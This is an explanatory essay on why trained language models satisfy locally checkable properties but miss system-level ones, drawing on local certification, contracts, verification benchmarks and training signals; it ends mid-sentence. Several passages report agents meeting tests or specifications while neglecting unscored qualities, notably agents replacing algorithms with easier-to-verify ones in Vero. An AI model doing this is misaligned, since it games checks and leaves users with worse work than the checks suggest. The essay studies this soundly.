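# Why trained models satisfy locally checkable properties yet miss system-level ones

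## The hypothesis and the terms it needs

Large language models generate text, and much of it has to work inside something larger, such as a function in a piece of software, a lemma in a proof, or a step in a plan. People who study the results repeatedly report that the pieces pass their checks, but the whole built from them is slow, insecure, inconsistent or hard to change. One hypothesis attributes this pattern to training. Developers can easily reward a model for getting a small piece right but can seldom reward it for getting a whole system right, so the model gets better at pieces than at wholes.

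Suppose a company runs a web service with ten routes, which are addresses that a browser or an app can call to read or change data. Nine of the routes first check that the caller has logged in. A model writes the tenth, which deletes an invoice without making this check. The test for the new route creates an invoice, calls the route and confirms that the invoice is gone. This test and the tests for the other nine routes all pass, but anyone on the internet can now delete the company's invoices.

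A property is locally checkable if a reviewer can judge it by looking at one small part at a time. Whether the tenth route deletes the right invoice is one example. A system-level property, such as every route requiring a login, depends on how the parts fit together. Many services have public routes on purpose, so a reviewer can tell that the tenth route's missing login check is a mistake only by comparing it with the other nine routes, which require a login.

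Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, use nearly the same case to illustrate patches that are "locally valid but globally incoherent", and turn it into a mechanical rule. Their program groups routes by address and finds the most common login check in each group of four or more. If at least 90% of the group has that check, the program flags any route that changes data without it. Nine out of ten just meets the threshold. The rule flagged nothing in 336 pieces of code by two models from 2024, and nothing in 43 AI-generated repositories (a repository is the full set of files in a software project). Mothukuri and Parizi point out that most of the AI-generated projects attach the login check once for the whole application, so there is no inconsistency to find. On this evidence, the missing check illustrates the problem clearly but is not a common instance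 of it. They did find other defects of the same kind, such as code that reads a setting no file declares.

Locally checkable and system-level properties differ by degree. A reviewer can spot a misspelled keyword in a single line. To check whether a function returns the right total, the reviewer has to read the function, and checking whether the helper it calls exists may require the rest of the file. Confirming that every route has a login check requires reading the whole repository. The files don't show how fast the system is under a thousand simultaneous users, so someone has to run it to find out. How easy the system is to change becomes clear only months later, when somebody tries to change it.

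The number of files involved is only a rough guide to where a property falls on this scale. Mothukuri and Parizi found structural defects at a rate of 16.1% on single-file tasks, 13.4% on multi-file tasks, and 44.6% on the ten tasks that cut across configuration, routing and data definitions. A property's place on the scale also depends on what people have written down. If the company has a rule that every route must begin with the login check, a reviewer who knows the rule can catch the fault from the tenth route alone. Computer scientists have worked out formal conditions under which such local checks are enough.

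### Three training signals

A training signal is whatever indicates during training that an output was good. Most of training consists of next-token prediction. The model reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the actual next token. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃, …, the objective is to maximize the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. The model described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens at this stage. The preceding text can span many files, so it can include information about whole systems. But the score is a sum over individual tokens, and a missing login check accounts for only a handful of tokens among thousands.

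In *Free Idea*, the programmer Kent Beck raises another concern about this stage. As he understands current practice, models learn from snapshots of code. A snapshot of a large project may contain an elaborate design pattern, but it doesn't show when or why the pattern stopped being a nuisance and became useful.

Later in training, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness as qualities that such a score has to capture for an explanation of an economic concept. A rater can judge those by reading the answer, but has little chance of judging how a piece of code will fit into a system they have never looked at.

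In test-based reinforcement learning, a program, often a test suite, scores each attempt, and the developers adjust the model to score higher. Lambert describes the cycle as sampling many answers, moving the model toward the correct ones, and repeating. In his example, the model must write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ..., where each number is the sum of the two before it). Three tests check the values at n = 0, 1 and 10, and the reward is 1 if all three are correct and 0 otherwise. The answer in the example earns the full reward, but it is very slow for large n because it computes the same values many times. It makes 177 function calls for n = 10 and about 41 billion for n = 50. None of the tests measures time, so a fast, correct function would earn the same reward.

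Developers rely on automatic checks partly because training produces too many attempts for people to read. Reflection generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks of reinforcement learning, and reading them at ten minutes each would take over 8,000 working years. Automatic checks are also more reliable. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an openly documented training recipe from Amazon, puts the stages with hard, verifiable rewards early and the human-preference stage last, because a model can game a preference score most easily. In its stage for coding agents, which are models that act in steps using tools such as a code editor and a test runner, the reward comes from running tests.

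Some of these tests check much more than a snippet, so training does not reward only small pieces. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a training set with 1,000 tasks in real repositories. Hidden tests check the requested change, and separate tests check that existing behavior still works. A model that breaks an old feature while adding a new one loses reward.

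### The claim and its predictions

The hypothesis is that models do worse on system-level properties than on locally checkable ones because training rewards the local ones often and the system-level ones rarely. If the hypothesis is right, the gap should change when developers change only what the training checks cover.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei states the general idea that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train a model to do it. He names five conditions that make a task trainable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked from worse to better. Ease of later change fails the speed condition, and arguably the agreement condition too. One of Wei's examples shows that "easy to verify" can be ambiguous. Building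 a site like Instagram takes a team years, he writes, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. That holds for what a visitor can see, but a layperson who clicked through the invoice service would find nothing wrong with it.

Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, has similarly argued that a network can learn to do a task extremely well if it can restart the task, try many times and get an automatic score (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, 2025). In April 2026, he credited the rapid progress in coding both to explicit rewards such as unit tests and to money, since coding is worth more to business customers and most of the staff work on it (quoted in Willison, 2026). The commercial motive makes it harder to tell how much of the progress came from the rewards, because the properties that are easy to reward may also be the ones that companies most wanted to improve.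 Karpathy also describes a coding agent that spends an hour coherently restructuring an entire code base, so the hypothesis should be about a gap between locally checkable and system-level properties at any overall level of skill, rather than a general failure on whole systems.

If the hypothesis is right, the deficit should be largest for properties that no training check covers, and it should shrink when developers add such a check to training. Size matters only because small parts are easier to check. Models should therefore also do poorly on the speed of the Fibonacci function, a local property, as long as no test measures time. They should do comparatively well at keeping old features working, which involves the whole repository, because some training rewards it. If models did as badly at this as at properties that no training check covers, that would count against the hypothesis.

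The added check has to be part of training, because giving an agent a test suite while it works changes the agent's goal without changing the model. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave test suites to two commercial coding agents at Microsoft while the agents worked. They concluded that once the tests define "done", whatever the tests do not score "becomes optional". This fits the hypothesis, but they say their experiment cannot settle whether the habit came from training on test rewards or from something more intrinsic to the models.

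### Rival explanations

At least four other accounts would produce the same pattern:

- The model cannot see the whole system, because its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, holds only some of the files.
- Nobody stated the requirement, and the tenth route lacks a login check because the request never mentioned one.
- Small errors accumulate, so that a whole with many parts usually contains at least one bad part.
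- Human programmers fail in the same way, which would put the blame on large systems and not on how models learn.

The rival explanations call for different remedies: more context, fuller instructions, more accurate parts. More than one can also be true at once. If human programmers neglect system-level properties, models learn next-token prediction from code that reflects this neglect, and the fourth account then overlaps with the training hypothesis. Experiments can rule out some of the rivals. Ma and colleagues gave their agents a complete running program as the specification and explicitly required reusable components, so an unstated requirement is an unlikely explanation. Context windows have also grown, and Beam's holds a million tokens, but a model can still fail to use a file in its window.

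### The independence baseline

Simple arithmetic can test the third rival, accumulation. Suppose a whole has n parts, and a model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole is right is then pⁿ, which we call the independence baseline. With p = 0.95 and n = 8, it is about 0.66, so the model will fail on about a third of eight-part systems even if it has no weakness at fitting parts together. To reach 95% on the whole, it would need about 99.4% on each part. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) treats the product rule as something an optimal reasoning model should satisfy on independent questions, with accuracy decaying exponentially as steps are added.

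A low score on wholes therefore does not by itself show a difficulty specific to wholes, because accumulated failures in the parts can lower the score as far as pⁿ. Only a score below pⁿ shows such a difficulty. In the web service, an extreme case, every route passes its own tests, so the baseline is 1¹⁰ = 1, yet the service is insecure. A score below the baseline does not show that training is the cause, since a model given only half the files would also score below it.

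In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) state that the product rule assumes that the parts succeed independently and that each part is as easy inside the whole as it is alone. Independence often fails in a harmless direction. If some systems are easier than others, successes cluster and the whole succeeds more often than pⁿ, so a result below pⁿ is more telling. When parts differ in difficulty, the baseline should be the product of their separate rates rather than their average raised to a power. For example, rates of 0.99 and 0.50 give a product of 0.495, while squaring their average gives 0.555, which is too high.

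Measuring success over repeated attempts can also mislead. Liu and colleagues prove that, under these same assumptions, the chance that at least one of several attempts gets both parts right is lower than the product of the chances of getting each part right at least once. With two parts at 50% each and four attempts, the chance of getting both right in the same attempt is 68%, while the product is 88%. A researcher who used 88% as the baseline would wrongly infer a deficit.

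A well-known result in formal verification shows why it is important to measure p properly. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to write contracts, which state what each function requires and guarantees, for programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves such statements mechanically. About 58% of outputs passed on an existing set of single-function tasks, compared with 3.7% on new programs of two to five functions. If p were 58%, the baseline would be about 20% for three functions and 7% for five, both above 3.7%. But the single-function figure comes from a different dataset, and Xu and colleagues deliberately built their programs from more complicated functions. If the models could handle only one in three of those functions alone, 3.7% of three-function programs would pass even if combining the functions added no difficulty.

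*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests skills alone and in pairs on the same material. Each skill is a small block of learned input that makes a frozen language model transform a string of digits, for instance by shifting it left or swapping neighboring digits. A pair counts as interfering only if accuracy on the combined task is significantly below the product of the two individual accuracies in at least two of three training runs. All 27 ordered pairs met that criterion on each of four models. In one variant, the median pair scored 0.3% even though every skill scored 100% alone, so accumulated error cannot explain the drop.

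When the same skills were paired with an operation that had appeared beside them in training, median accuracy was 100%. This is the expected result if models learn to combine the things that training combines. However, the model had also learned the familiar partners differently from the unfamiliar ones, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of familiarity and learning method. The experiment also used models of at most seven billion parameters on toy tasks, which are very different from an agent's work on a repository.

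## When local checks guarantee the whole

A reviewer who reads a system one part at a time can vouch for the whole only if the property can be established from facts about small groups of neighboring parts. Researchers who study computer networks have defined this condition precisely. They treat a system as a graph, a set of nodes with links between some of them. In software, the nodes could be functions, with a link wherever one function calls another. The window of size k around a node contains every node at most k links away and the links among them.

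A property is locally checkable with windows of size k if there is a test A for single windows such that a graph has the property exactly when every window passes. In symbols, a graph G has the property if and only if A(G[v, k]) = 1 for every node v, where G[v, k] is the window around v and 1 means a pass. The size k must stay fixed as the system grows, because otherwise a window could cover the entire system.

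"Exactly" means that a good system must pass in every window and a bad system must fail in at least one. The tests for the invoice service don't meet the second condition, because all ten routes pass even though anyone on the internet can delete an invoice.

### Colorings, cycles and certificates

A coloring of a graph is valid if no two linked nodes have the same color. Windows of size 1 are enough to check this, because any violation involves two neighbors. Naor and Stockmeyer gave the general definition in *What Can Be Computed Locally?*, first presented in 1993. The definition consists of a window size, a finite set of labels (such as colors) and a finite list of permitted windows. A labeling is legal if every window in the graph appears on the list.

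A property that is easy to check locally can be impossible to produce locally. Naor and Stockmeyer cite a proof by Nathan Linial that no procedure can color a ring with three colors if each node's color can depend only on a window of fixed size. Programmers who each see only the neighboring parts may therefore be unable to produce a property, even if any one of them could spot violations of it.

The absence of cycles, however, can't be checked through small windows. Suppose each service in a company's system waits at startup for at most one other service to be ready. If the services form a chain, they all start, because the last one waits for nothing, but if they form a ring, none of them starts. Removing one wait outside any given window of a long ring turns the ring into a chain and leaves the window unchanged. A correct test has to pass the chain, so it must pass that window. The same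 is true of every other window, so the test passes the ring as well. A test with larger windows fails in the same way on a longer ring.

Local checks can become sufficient if each node carries an extra label, called a certificate. To tell a path from a ring, *Introduction to local certification* (2019) proposes labeling each node with its distance from one end. In the startup example, the service that waits for nothing gets 0, and every other service gets one more than the service it waits for. A reviewer compares each service's label only with the label of the service it waits for. On a ring, the labels would have to rise by one at every step and still return to the starting value, which is impossible, so any labeling of a ring fails at least one check. For a million services, each label needs only about 20 bits.

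Korman, Kutten and Peleg's *Proof labeling schemes* describes such a scheme as a pair of algorithms, one that assigns labels and one that uses them to verify the global property. The second algorithm detects any fault even if the first assigns bad labels, though bad labels can cause false alarms.

In the invoice service, the property "nobody can delete an invoice without logging in" concerns every chain of calls from the public internet to the deleting function, and a chain may run through a dozen files. One bit per function would be enough to make this property locally checkable. A programmer marks each function "open" if a caller who hasn't logged in can reach it, and "guarded" otherwise. A reviewer then confirms that the public entry points are open, that the deleting function is guarded, and that no open function calls a guarded one without a login check in between. An unprotected chain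 would begin at an open function and end at a guarded one, so somewhere along it an open function would have to call a guarded one with no login check, and whoever reviewed that call would see the fault. *Locally Checkable Proofs in Distributed Computing* (Göös and Suomela, 2016) lists this kind of property, that no path leads from one node to another, among those that need only a constant number of bits per node.

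Göös and Suomela sort properties by the size of the certificate they need. Two bits per node are enough to show that a graph can be colored with three colors, because the certificate is the coloring itself. Showing that three colors are not enough takes a number of bits per node that grows at least as fast as n²/log n, where n is the number of nodes. Any property of a connected graph becomes locally checkable if every node carries a map of the entire graph. For a thousand nodes, that map takes about half a million bits, and a reviewer who reads it to check one part is reading a description of the whole system. So the difference between locally checkable and system-level properties is partly how much extra information someone has to write down before small checks are enough.

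### Contracts

Contracts are certificates for the boundaries between functions. A contract has a precondition, which states what the function requires of its input, and a postcondition, which states what it guarantees about its output. Suppose the output of function f goes into function g. A verifier has three things to establish:

- If the input x meets f's precondition, then f(x) meets f's postcondition.
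- Any value y that meets f's postcondition also meets g's precondition.
- If y meets g's precondition, then g(y) meets g's postcondition.

Together, these three checks imply that any input acceptable to f produces a final output that meets g's postcondition. The first and third checks each involve the code of one function, and the second involves no code. A chain of a hundred functions needs more checks, but the individual checks are no larger.

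*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from an operating system. A function takes the width of a memory address in bits and returns the largest possible address. Its precondition is that the width is between 32 and 52, and its postcondition is that the result is below 2⁵². A programmer who calls the function must prove that the width is in range, and can then rely on the bound without reading the function's code.

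Functions that are each correct can still fail the second check. Suppose one function counts a customer's orders this month and guarantees a result x ≥ 0. The next function divides the customer's total spending by x to get the average order, and requires x > 0. Both functions satisfy their contracts and pass their tests, but x ≥ 0 does not imply x > 0, so a customer with no orders causes a division by zero. A verifier would reject the program at the boundary between the functions without running it. A programmer could then make the second function handle zero, or skip the call for customers without orders. The choice depends on what the company wants to show these customers, which neither contract specifies.

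Verification can also fail when the program is correct. In Xu and colleagues' example, a function that adds up the digits of a number never returns a negative result, but its contract doesn't include that guarantee. The next function requires a non-negative input, so the verifier rejects a program that would run correctly.

### Properties that no part or run reveals

Contracts of this kind describe single runs of a program, but some requirements are about several runs at once. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named these requirements in *Hyperproperties* (2010). An ordinary property is a set of allowed runs, and a system has the property if each of its runs is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of allowed sets of runs, so checking a system for one requires comparing its runs with one another.

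Secrecy is the standard example of a hyperproperty. Suppose the invoice service answers "forbidden" when an outsider asks for an invoice that exists and "not found" when it doesn't. Each answer is reasonable alone, but together they let a competitor count the company's invoices by trying one number after another. Secrecy requires that any two runs with the same public inputs give the same public outputs, whatever the secret data, so a test that scores one run at a time cannot detect a violation. A programmer who anticipates the problem can run two copies of the service on different secret data and compare the answers, which turns the hyperproperty into an ordinary property of the pair. A limit on average response time is also a hyperproperty, because one slow answer does not violate it.

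In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety is a property of the whole system and can't be assessed component by component. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. Most likely, its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, and the software registered the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. In Leveson's analysis, the legs and the software both met their specified requirements, but the designers had missed the interaction between them.

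Certificates and contracts make a stated requirement easier to check, but they do much less to help anyone discover it. A better contract could have prevented the loss. If the software's precondition had ruled out false signals, a check against the behavior of the legs would have failed. But someone would first have had to realize that unfolding legs might trigger a false landing signal.

### Why formal proof is the favorable case

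In a formal mathematical proof, every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. To check a line, a program needs only that line, the lines it cites and the rule it uses. A proof of ten thousand lines is valid exactly when all ten thousand checks pass. Because a line may cite only lower-numbered lines, the reasoning can't be circular, just as the distance labels rule out a ring of waiting services.

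Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI. The theorem specifies everything the proof has to achieve, so the model can't miss an unstated requirement. A proof checker finds a wrong step at once, so the model can fix it before going on and small errors don't accumulate unnoticed. Developers can also use the checker's result as a reward in training.

Proofs about software benefit in the same way. Yang and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a file from an unfinished operating system project. The file contained ten lemmas (intermediate results) that the human experts had not yet proved. In 12 minutes and for $11, the model produced a version that passed the verifier. It also completed 23 of 25 other unfinished proofs in the project. Because the verifier checks the proofs, people can accept these results without trusting the model or following its reasoning.

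People still have to judge whether the statement is the right one. One of the ten lemmas was that removing the first element of a list leaves a list that does not contain that element. This is false for the list [1, 1]. After several failed attempts, the model found the counterexample and added the condition that the list has no duplicates. Human experts confirmed this correction and four others. The error was discovered because the false lemma had no proof, but a true statement weaker than its author intended would have passed the verifier without warning.

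### Models that write contracts

Researchers can use verified software to measure whether models write parts that fit together. Xu and colleagues reported the 3.7% success rate for multi-function Dafny programs on their benchmark, DafnyCOMP. They took 300 programs that already passed the verifier, each a chain of functions, and deleted the contracts for models to rewrite. About 96% of the outputs were syntactically valid, so syntax errors caused few of the failures. The programs contain 3.2 functions on average. If models succeed on 58% of single functions, and success on each function is independent of the others, they would succeed on about 18% of the programs.

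That baseline is probably too high, because DafnyCOMP's functions come from roughly the most complex 30% of their source. Comparisons with other single-function sets are also limited because the tasks differ. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) reported a best result of 68%, but its models only had to fill in hints that help the verifier, while DafnyCOMP requires models to write the contracts themselves. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model in a later test on DafnyBench reached about 89%, whereas DafnyCOMP's models date from 2024 and 2025. Isolating the difficulty of fitting functions together would require deleting the contracts from the same functions one at a time and testing the same models on them.

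The 3.7% figure is doubtful. The results that Xu and colleagues list for 13 models average only about 1.3%, even with eight attempts per program. The version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 has 400 programs, including 100 in which the calls branch. In that version, the best model verifies 2% of the chains within eight attempts, down from 7% in the first version, and most models stay below 1%. Success is close to zero in both versions, but these numbers can't support a precise comparison with a baseline.

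Xu and colleagues also sorted 900 failures by cause. In 39% of them, the contracts did not pass the needed facts from one function to the next. Another 22% had code that contradicted its own annotations, in one case an assertion that 0 ≥ 1, and 14% had faulty inductive reasoning, such as a loop condition that the loop did not preserve. These last two kinds of mistake can occur within a single function, so only the 39% clearly concerned how functions fit together.

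They infer from the near-uniform failure that the limit lies in the architecture of language models. How they built the benchmark is evidence against this. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the programs, including their contracts, from Python into Dafny. It succeeded less than 5% of the time when translating a program in one pass, but 47% of the programs verified when it worked fragment by fragment, with the verifier checking each piece and up to ten rounds of corrections. The same model, tested on the finished benchmark, restored the contracts of about 3% of the programs in eight attempts. The two tasks are not identical, since a translator can choose code that is easy to verify. Still, a model of the same architecture produced hundreds of verified multi-function programs once it received feedback on where its contracts failed.

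### Proofs inside real systems

Later benchmarks let models use a verifier, and models do much better on them. VeruSAGE-Bench has 849 proof tasks from eight projects, including operating systems and storage systems, written in the programming language Rust and verified with a tool called Verus. The model receives the code and all the contracts and has to prove that one function meets its contract. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of the tasks.

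Each of these tasks is one part of a system that human experts had already divided up. Yang and colleagues therefore made a harder version of the 460 tasks in which the experts had relied on lemmas. The standard version states those lemmas, but the harder one omits them, so the model has to find its own intermediate steps. Opus 4.5's success rate fell only from 92% to 87%. The experts used nearly five lemmas per task. If the model had needed to prove the same lemmas, each with a 94% chance of success, and then the main result with a 92% chance, its overall success rate would have been about 68%, assuming independence. Its actual rate was well above that, so the model was mostly able to divide up the proofs itself, though the average cost rose to $52 per task.

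The exception was a controller for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. Opus 4.5 proved 83% of the controller's tasks with the lemma statements but only 41% of the harder versions without them. Yang and colleagues trace much of the difficulty in this project to inductive invariants. To prove that an invariant always holds, it is enough to show that it holds at the start and that every step preserves it. This check is local because it considers one step at a time. But the invariant people want to prove often fails it. Suppose a counter starts at 0, each step adds 2, and the goal is to show that the counter never equals 5. "The counter is not 5" fails the check, since a step from 3 leads to 5, but the stronger statement "the counter is even" passes and implies the goal. The prover has to find the stronger statement, which in the Kubernetes controller can involve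 the state of the entire system.

Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that models are good at dividing a project-level goal into the right contracts for each function. VeruSAGE-Bench always supplies the contracts.

*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 statements from 23 software projects in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The model received either only the definitions and lemmas that the human proof depends on, or the whole repository, or as much of it as fit in its context window. With eight attempts and up to three rounds of repair, Google's Gemini 3 Pro proved 41% of the statements in the first condition and 35% in the second. Giving the model exactly the right material added six percentage points but left 59% of the statements unproved, which suggests that the rival explanation, that models fail because they cannot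 see the relevant parts, accounts for only some of the failures. Goedel-Prover-V2, a smaller model specialized in Lean proofs, proved less than 6% in either condition, so the advantages of mathematics do not carry over automatically to proofs about software.

Success fell as the chains of definitions and lemmas behind a statement grew longer. Given only the relevant material, Gemini proved 38% of statements whose longest chain had one to three links, 26% at four to six, and 21% at seven or more. Xin and colleagues don't explain why all three rates are below the overall 41%, so the trend is more trustworthy than the individual figures. Statements with long chains may also be harder in other ways. On a separate set of 100 tasks, Gemini's success rose from 41% to 65% when it could also see earlier lemma statements from the same file. As in the Kubernetes project, the model did much better when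 people had already found the intermediate steps.

### Whole repositories

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) comes closest to testing whole systems. Its benchmark has 43 Lean repositories with a total of 2,705 specifications, which are formal statements of what the code must do. An agent receives the specifications and function types, and has 90 minutes to write the code and prove that it meets every specification. The strongest agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort, completed 27 of the 43 repositories. It proved 87.3% of the specifications overall, but none on the hardest repositories.

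The agent proved 87.3% of specifications and completed 27 of 43 repositories, which is more than the independence baseline predicts. An average repository has 63 specifications, and 0.873 to the power 63 is about 0.02%. Repositories vary in size, but even if all of them had only ten specifications, the baseline would predict about 11 complete repositories. The agent's failures were concentrated in certain repositories, and nine of the 16 unfinished ones had more than ten specifications left. Ye and colleagues read the contrast between 87.3% and 27 of 43 as a sign that the obstacle is organizing a repository, not proving individual specifications. The baseline points the other way, because any separate weakness in fitting parts together was too small to pull the result below it.

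According to Ye and colleagues, the specifications left unproved in a repository typically depend on the same few invariants, which the agent never found. Missing a single system-level invariant can therefore block dozens of proofs. In 80 of the 82 complete solutions across all agents and settings, the agent had built at least one lemma that it used for two or more specifications.

The type of specification mattered more than where the code was. Specifications requiring an output to account for all the relevant inputs failed most often, 47% of the time across all agents. "Every route requires a login" is similarly a claim about every case. Specifications that mentioned several functions, or code in another module, were hardly more likely to fail. This fits the view that the number of files is a poor guide to how hard a property is to check or achieve.

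The results also depended on how much the model reasoned. GPT-5.5 completed 27 repositories in the same 90 minutes at its highest effort setting, but only two at its default. This setting doesn't change the model's training, so a low score on whole systems can reflect too little work on the task as well as a weakness left by training.

Even a complete set of proofs covers only what the specifications mention. Ye and colleagues found five cases, across three of the repositories, in which agents had replaced an algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify. The agents proved all 250 specifications in these cases, but only 201 when they had to use the original algorithms. The new code met every specification but was less efficient.

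## How training rewards what a short check can see

At each stage of training, developers score only some properties of an output. The others may improve, stay the same or get worse.

### Next-token prediction

Next-token prediction trains a model to minimize the average of −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the tokens in the text. A token's loss is 0 if the model gave it probability 1, and about 2.3 if the model gave it probability 0.1.

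Suppose the invoice service's code is 10,000 tokens long. At the point where the tenth route's login check should begin, a model that ignores the other routes gives the right token a probability of 0.1. Considering those routes would raise this to 0.9 but lower the average loss per token by only 0.00022. Raising the probability of the right token at every position by 1% of its value would lower the average loss by 0.01, about 45 times as much.

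Models can predict most tokens from nearby text alone. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, studied tokens that a model predicted correctly and confidently from the full preceding text in news articles, government reports, book chapters and other documents. They looked for the shortest stretch of text just before each token that still gave the right prediction. In 75–80% of cases, the last 96 tokens were enough, even when thousands were available. They conclude that standard training objectives are skewed toward short-range dependencies. Their selection probably exaggerates the skew, because tokens that depend on distant text are harder to predict and so more likely to be excluded.

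Paul, Helm and colleagues (2026), in *OctoLong*, made a similar measurement on code. They counted the tokens whose probability rose more than about sevenfold when a model could see the full preceding text instead of only the last 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. In code from single repositories, 1.82% of tokens met this test. The share rose to about 7% when they added code from the outside libraries each file uses.

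A share of 1.82% is still about 18 billion tokens in every trillion, so this stage does carry a signal about distant code. Its strength depends on how developers assemble the data. According to *On Pretraining for Project-Level Code Completion* (2025), developers traditionally trained code models on individual files. With that setup, knowledge of other files cannot lower the loss. Newer models also train on whole repositories. Paul and colleagues replaced 12% of the usual long-text data with their cross-repository code, and the resulting models understood repositories substantially better, with no change to the loss function.

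Some system-level properties are also easy to predict from nearby text. If the other nine routes appear just above the tenth in the same file, and all begin with the login check, a model will very likely continue the pattern. It has much less evidence of the pattern if each route has its own file.

### The globality barrier

A model can also fail to learn a property of its whole input even when the input is short and every training example includes the right answer. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines this failure in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models.

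Their main test resembles the services that wait for one another at startup. The input lists the links among 2n nodes, which form either one ring or two separate rings of n nodes each, and the model must determine whether two marked nodes are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so a model that uses fewer than n links can do no better than chance. The amount of training that small transformers needed grew roughly exponentially with n. One with 10 million parameters failed at n = 7 and above, even after 100,000 training steps with 512 new examples per step.

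Abbe and colleagues express the difficulty of a task as its globality degree. This is the smallest number of input positions that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, carry usable information about the answer. In symbols, it is the size of the smallest set S for which

I(X[S], P̂; Y) ≥ n^(−c) for some constant c.

Here X[S] is the input at the positions in S, P̂ is the token count, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The ring task has a globality degree of at least n.

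They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing on a task if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove a narrower result for one variant of the ring task, with either one ring of 3n nodes or three rings of n, and for transformers whose size and training grow at most polynomially with n. These transformers start with random parameters, and every position can draw on every other, whereas in most language models a position can draw only on earlier ones. The barrier is to learning rather than capacity, since a deep enough transformer could solve the task if someone set its parameters correctly.

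A model can score well on such questions without learning to answer them. On random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 links, a transformer exceeded 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps, but it apparently relied on cues such as how many links each node had. Abbe and colleagues designed the ring task to remove these cues.

Models can overcome the barrier by writing intermediate steps, known as a scratchpad. Suppose a model has to compute the parity of ten particular bits in a long string, meaning whether they include an odd number of ones. Any nine of those bits give no information about the answer, so the globality degree is 10. If the model instead writes down the running parity after each bit, every step depends on only two earlier tokens. For the ring task, a scratchpad that follows the links from one marked node reduces the degree to 3, and a transformer then learned the task easily.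 The written steps resemble the certificates that make a global property locally checkable, because each step involves only a few items.

The choice of intermediate steps makes a large difference. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a small model needed about 60,000 training steps to learn to add several numbers directly, 10,000 when it first grouped the digits by decimal place, and 1,000 when it also wrote out the sum for each place. But Abbe and colleagues prove that on their ring variant, giving a model room for a scratchpad doesn't help if training scores only the final answer. Even a model taught to use a scratchpad well can fail on longer problems. A transformer that had learned to follow 6 links failed on 12, but succeeded once they made each step depend only on the question and the latest step.

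Later work has raised doubts about the conjecture. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out that the parity of an entire string has a low globality degree, because the definition takes the number of ones as given. The conjecture therefore predicts that this task is learnable. But in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found that small transformers could not even fit their training data on eight-bit strings, where accuracy stayed between 50% and 59%. This does not refute the conjecture, because their transformers let each position draw only on earlier positions, but other obstacles to learning clearly exist.

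Altabaa and colleagues also changed the training signal on a simpler task, deciding whether a given link appears in a graph. Small transformers failed to learn it from the final answer alone, but learned it when training scored a prediction for every link. This complicates the training hypothesis, because developers who add a system-level check to training may see little improvement if it returns a single verdict on the whole system. These experiments trained small networks from scratch, though. With reasoning enabled, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved most of the same tasks at sizes up to 128.

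### Finished code without its reasons

Even a whole repository gives a model mostly the results of design decisions. Beck complains that models add backward-compatibility code even when no older version exists, presumably because large code bases contain so much of it. Beck proposes training on sequences of small changes, but calls this complete speculation.

Beck's description of training on snapshots is not accurate for every model, because some developers already train on changes. *Seed-Coder* (2025) collected 74 million commits, which are recorded changes to a repository, from 140,000 projects. The model saw the message describing a change and some of the earlier code, and had to predict which files changed and how. This data totaled about 100 billion tokens.

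Commits often record what changed but not why. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) read the messages, discussions, reviews and code comments connected with 63 commits in five Java projects. They found the goal of the change for 61 commits, but the need behind it for only 34, the rejected alternatives for nine, side effects for two, and constraints on the solution for none. They did not search chat logs or mailing lists, where developers may have explained more. *Lore* (2026) argues that decision records usually cover large choices, such as which database to use, and that the reasons for smaller choices, such as how one function handles errors, are lost most often.

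Training data does contain some of this knowledge. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) notes that reviews and accepted changes often reveal a project's conventions and each component's responsibilities. It also cites work that extracted design constraints from real change requests and found quality requirements that test pass rates miss. A model can learn such rules where people wrote them down, but next-token prediction doesn't train it to prefer a design for a benefit the text never mentions.

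### What a rater can see

In the stage based on human ratings, a second model learns to assign each answer a score r, usually so that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

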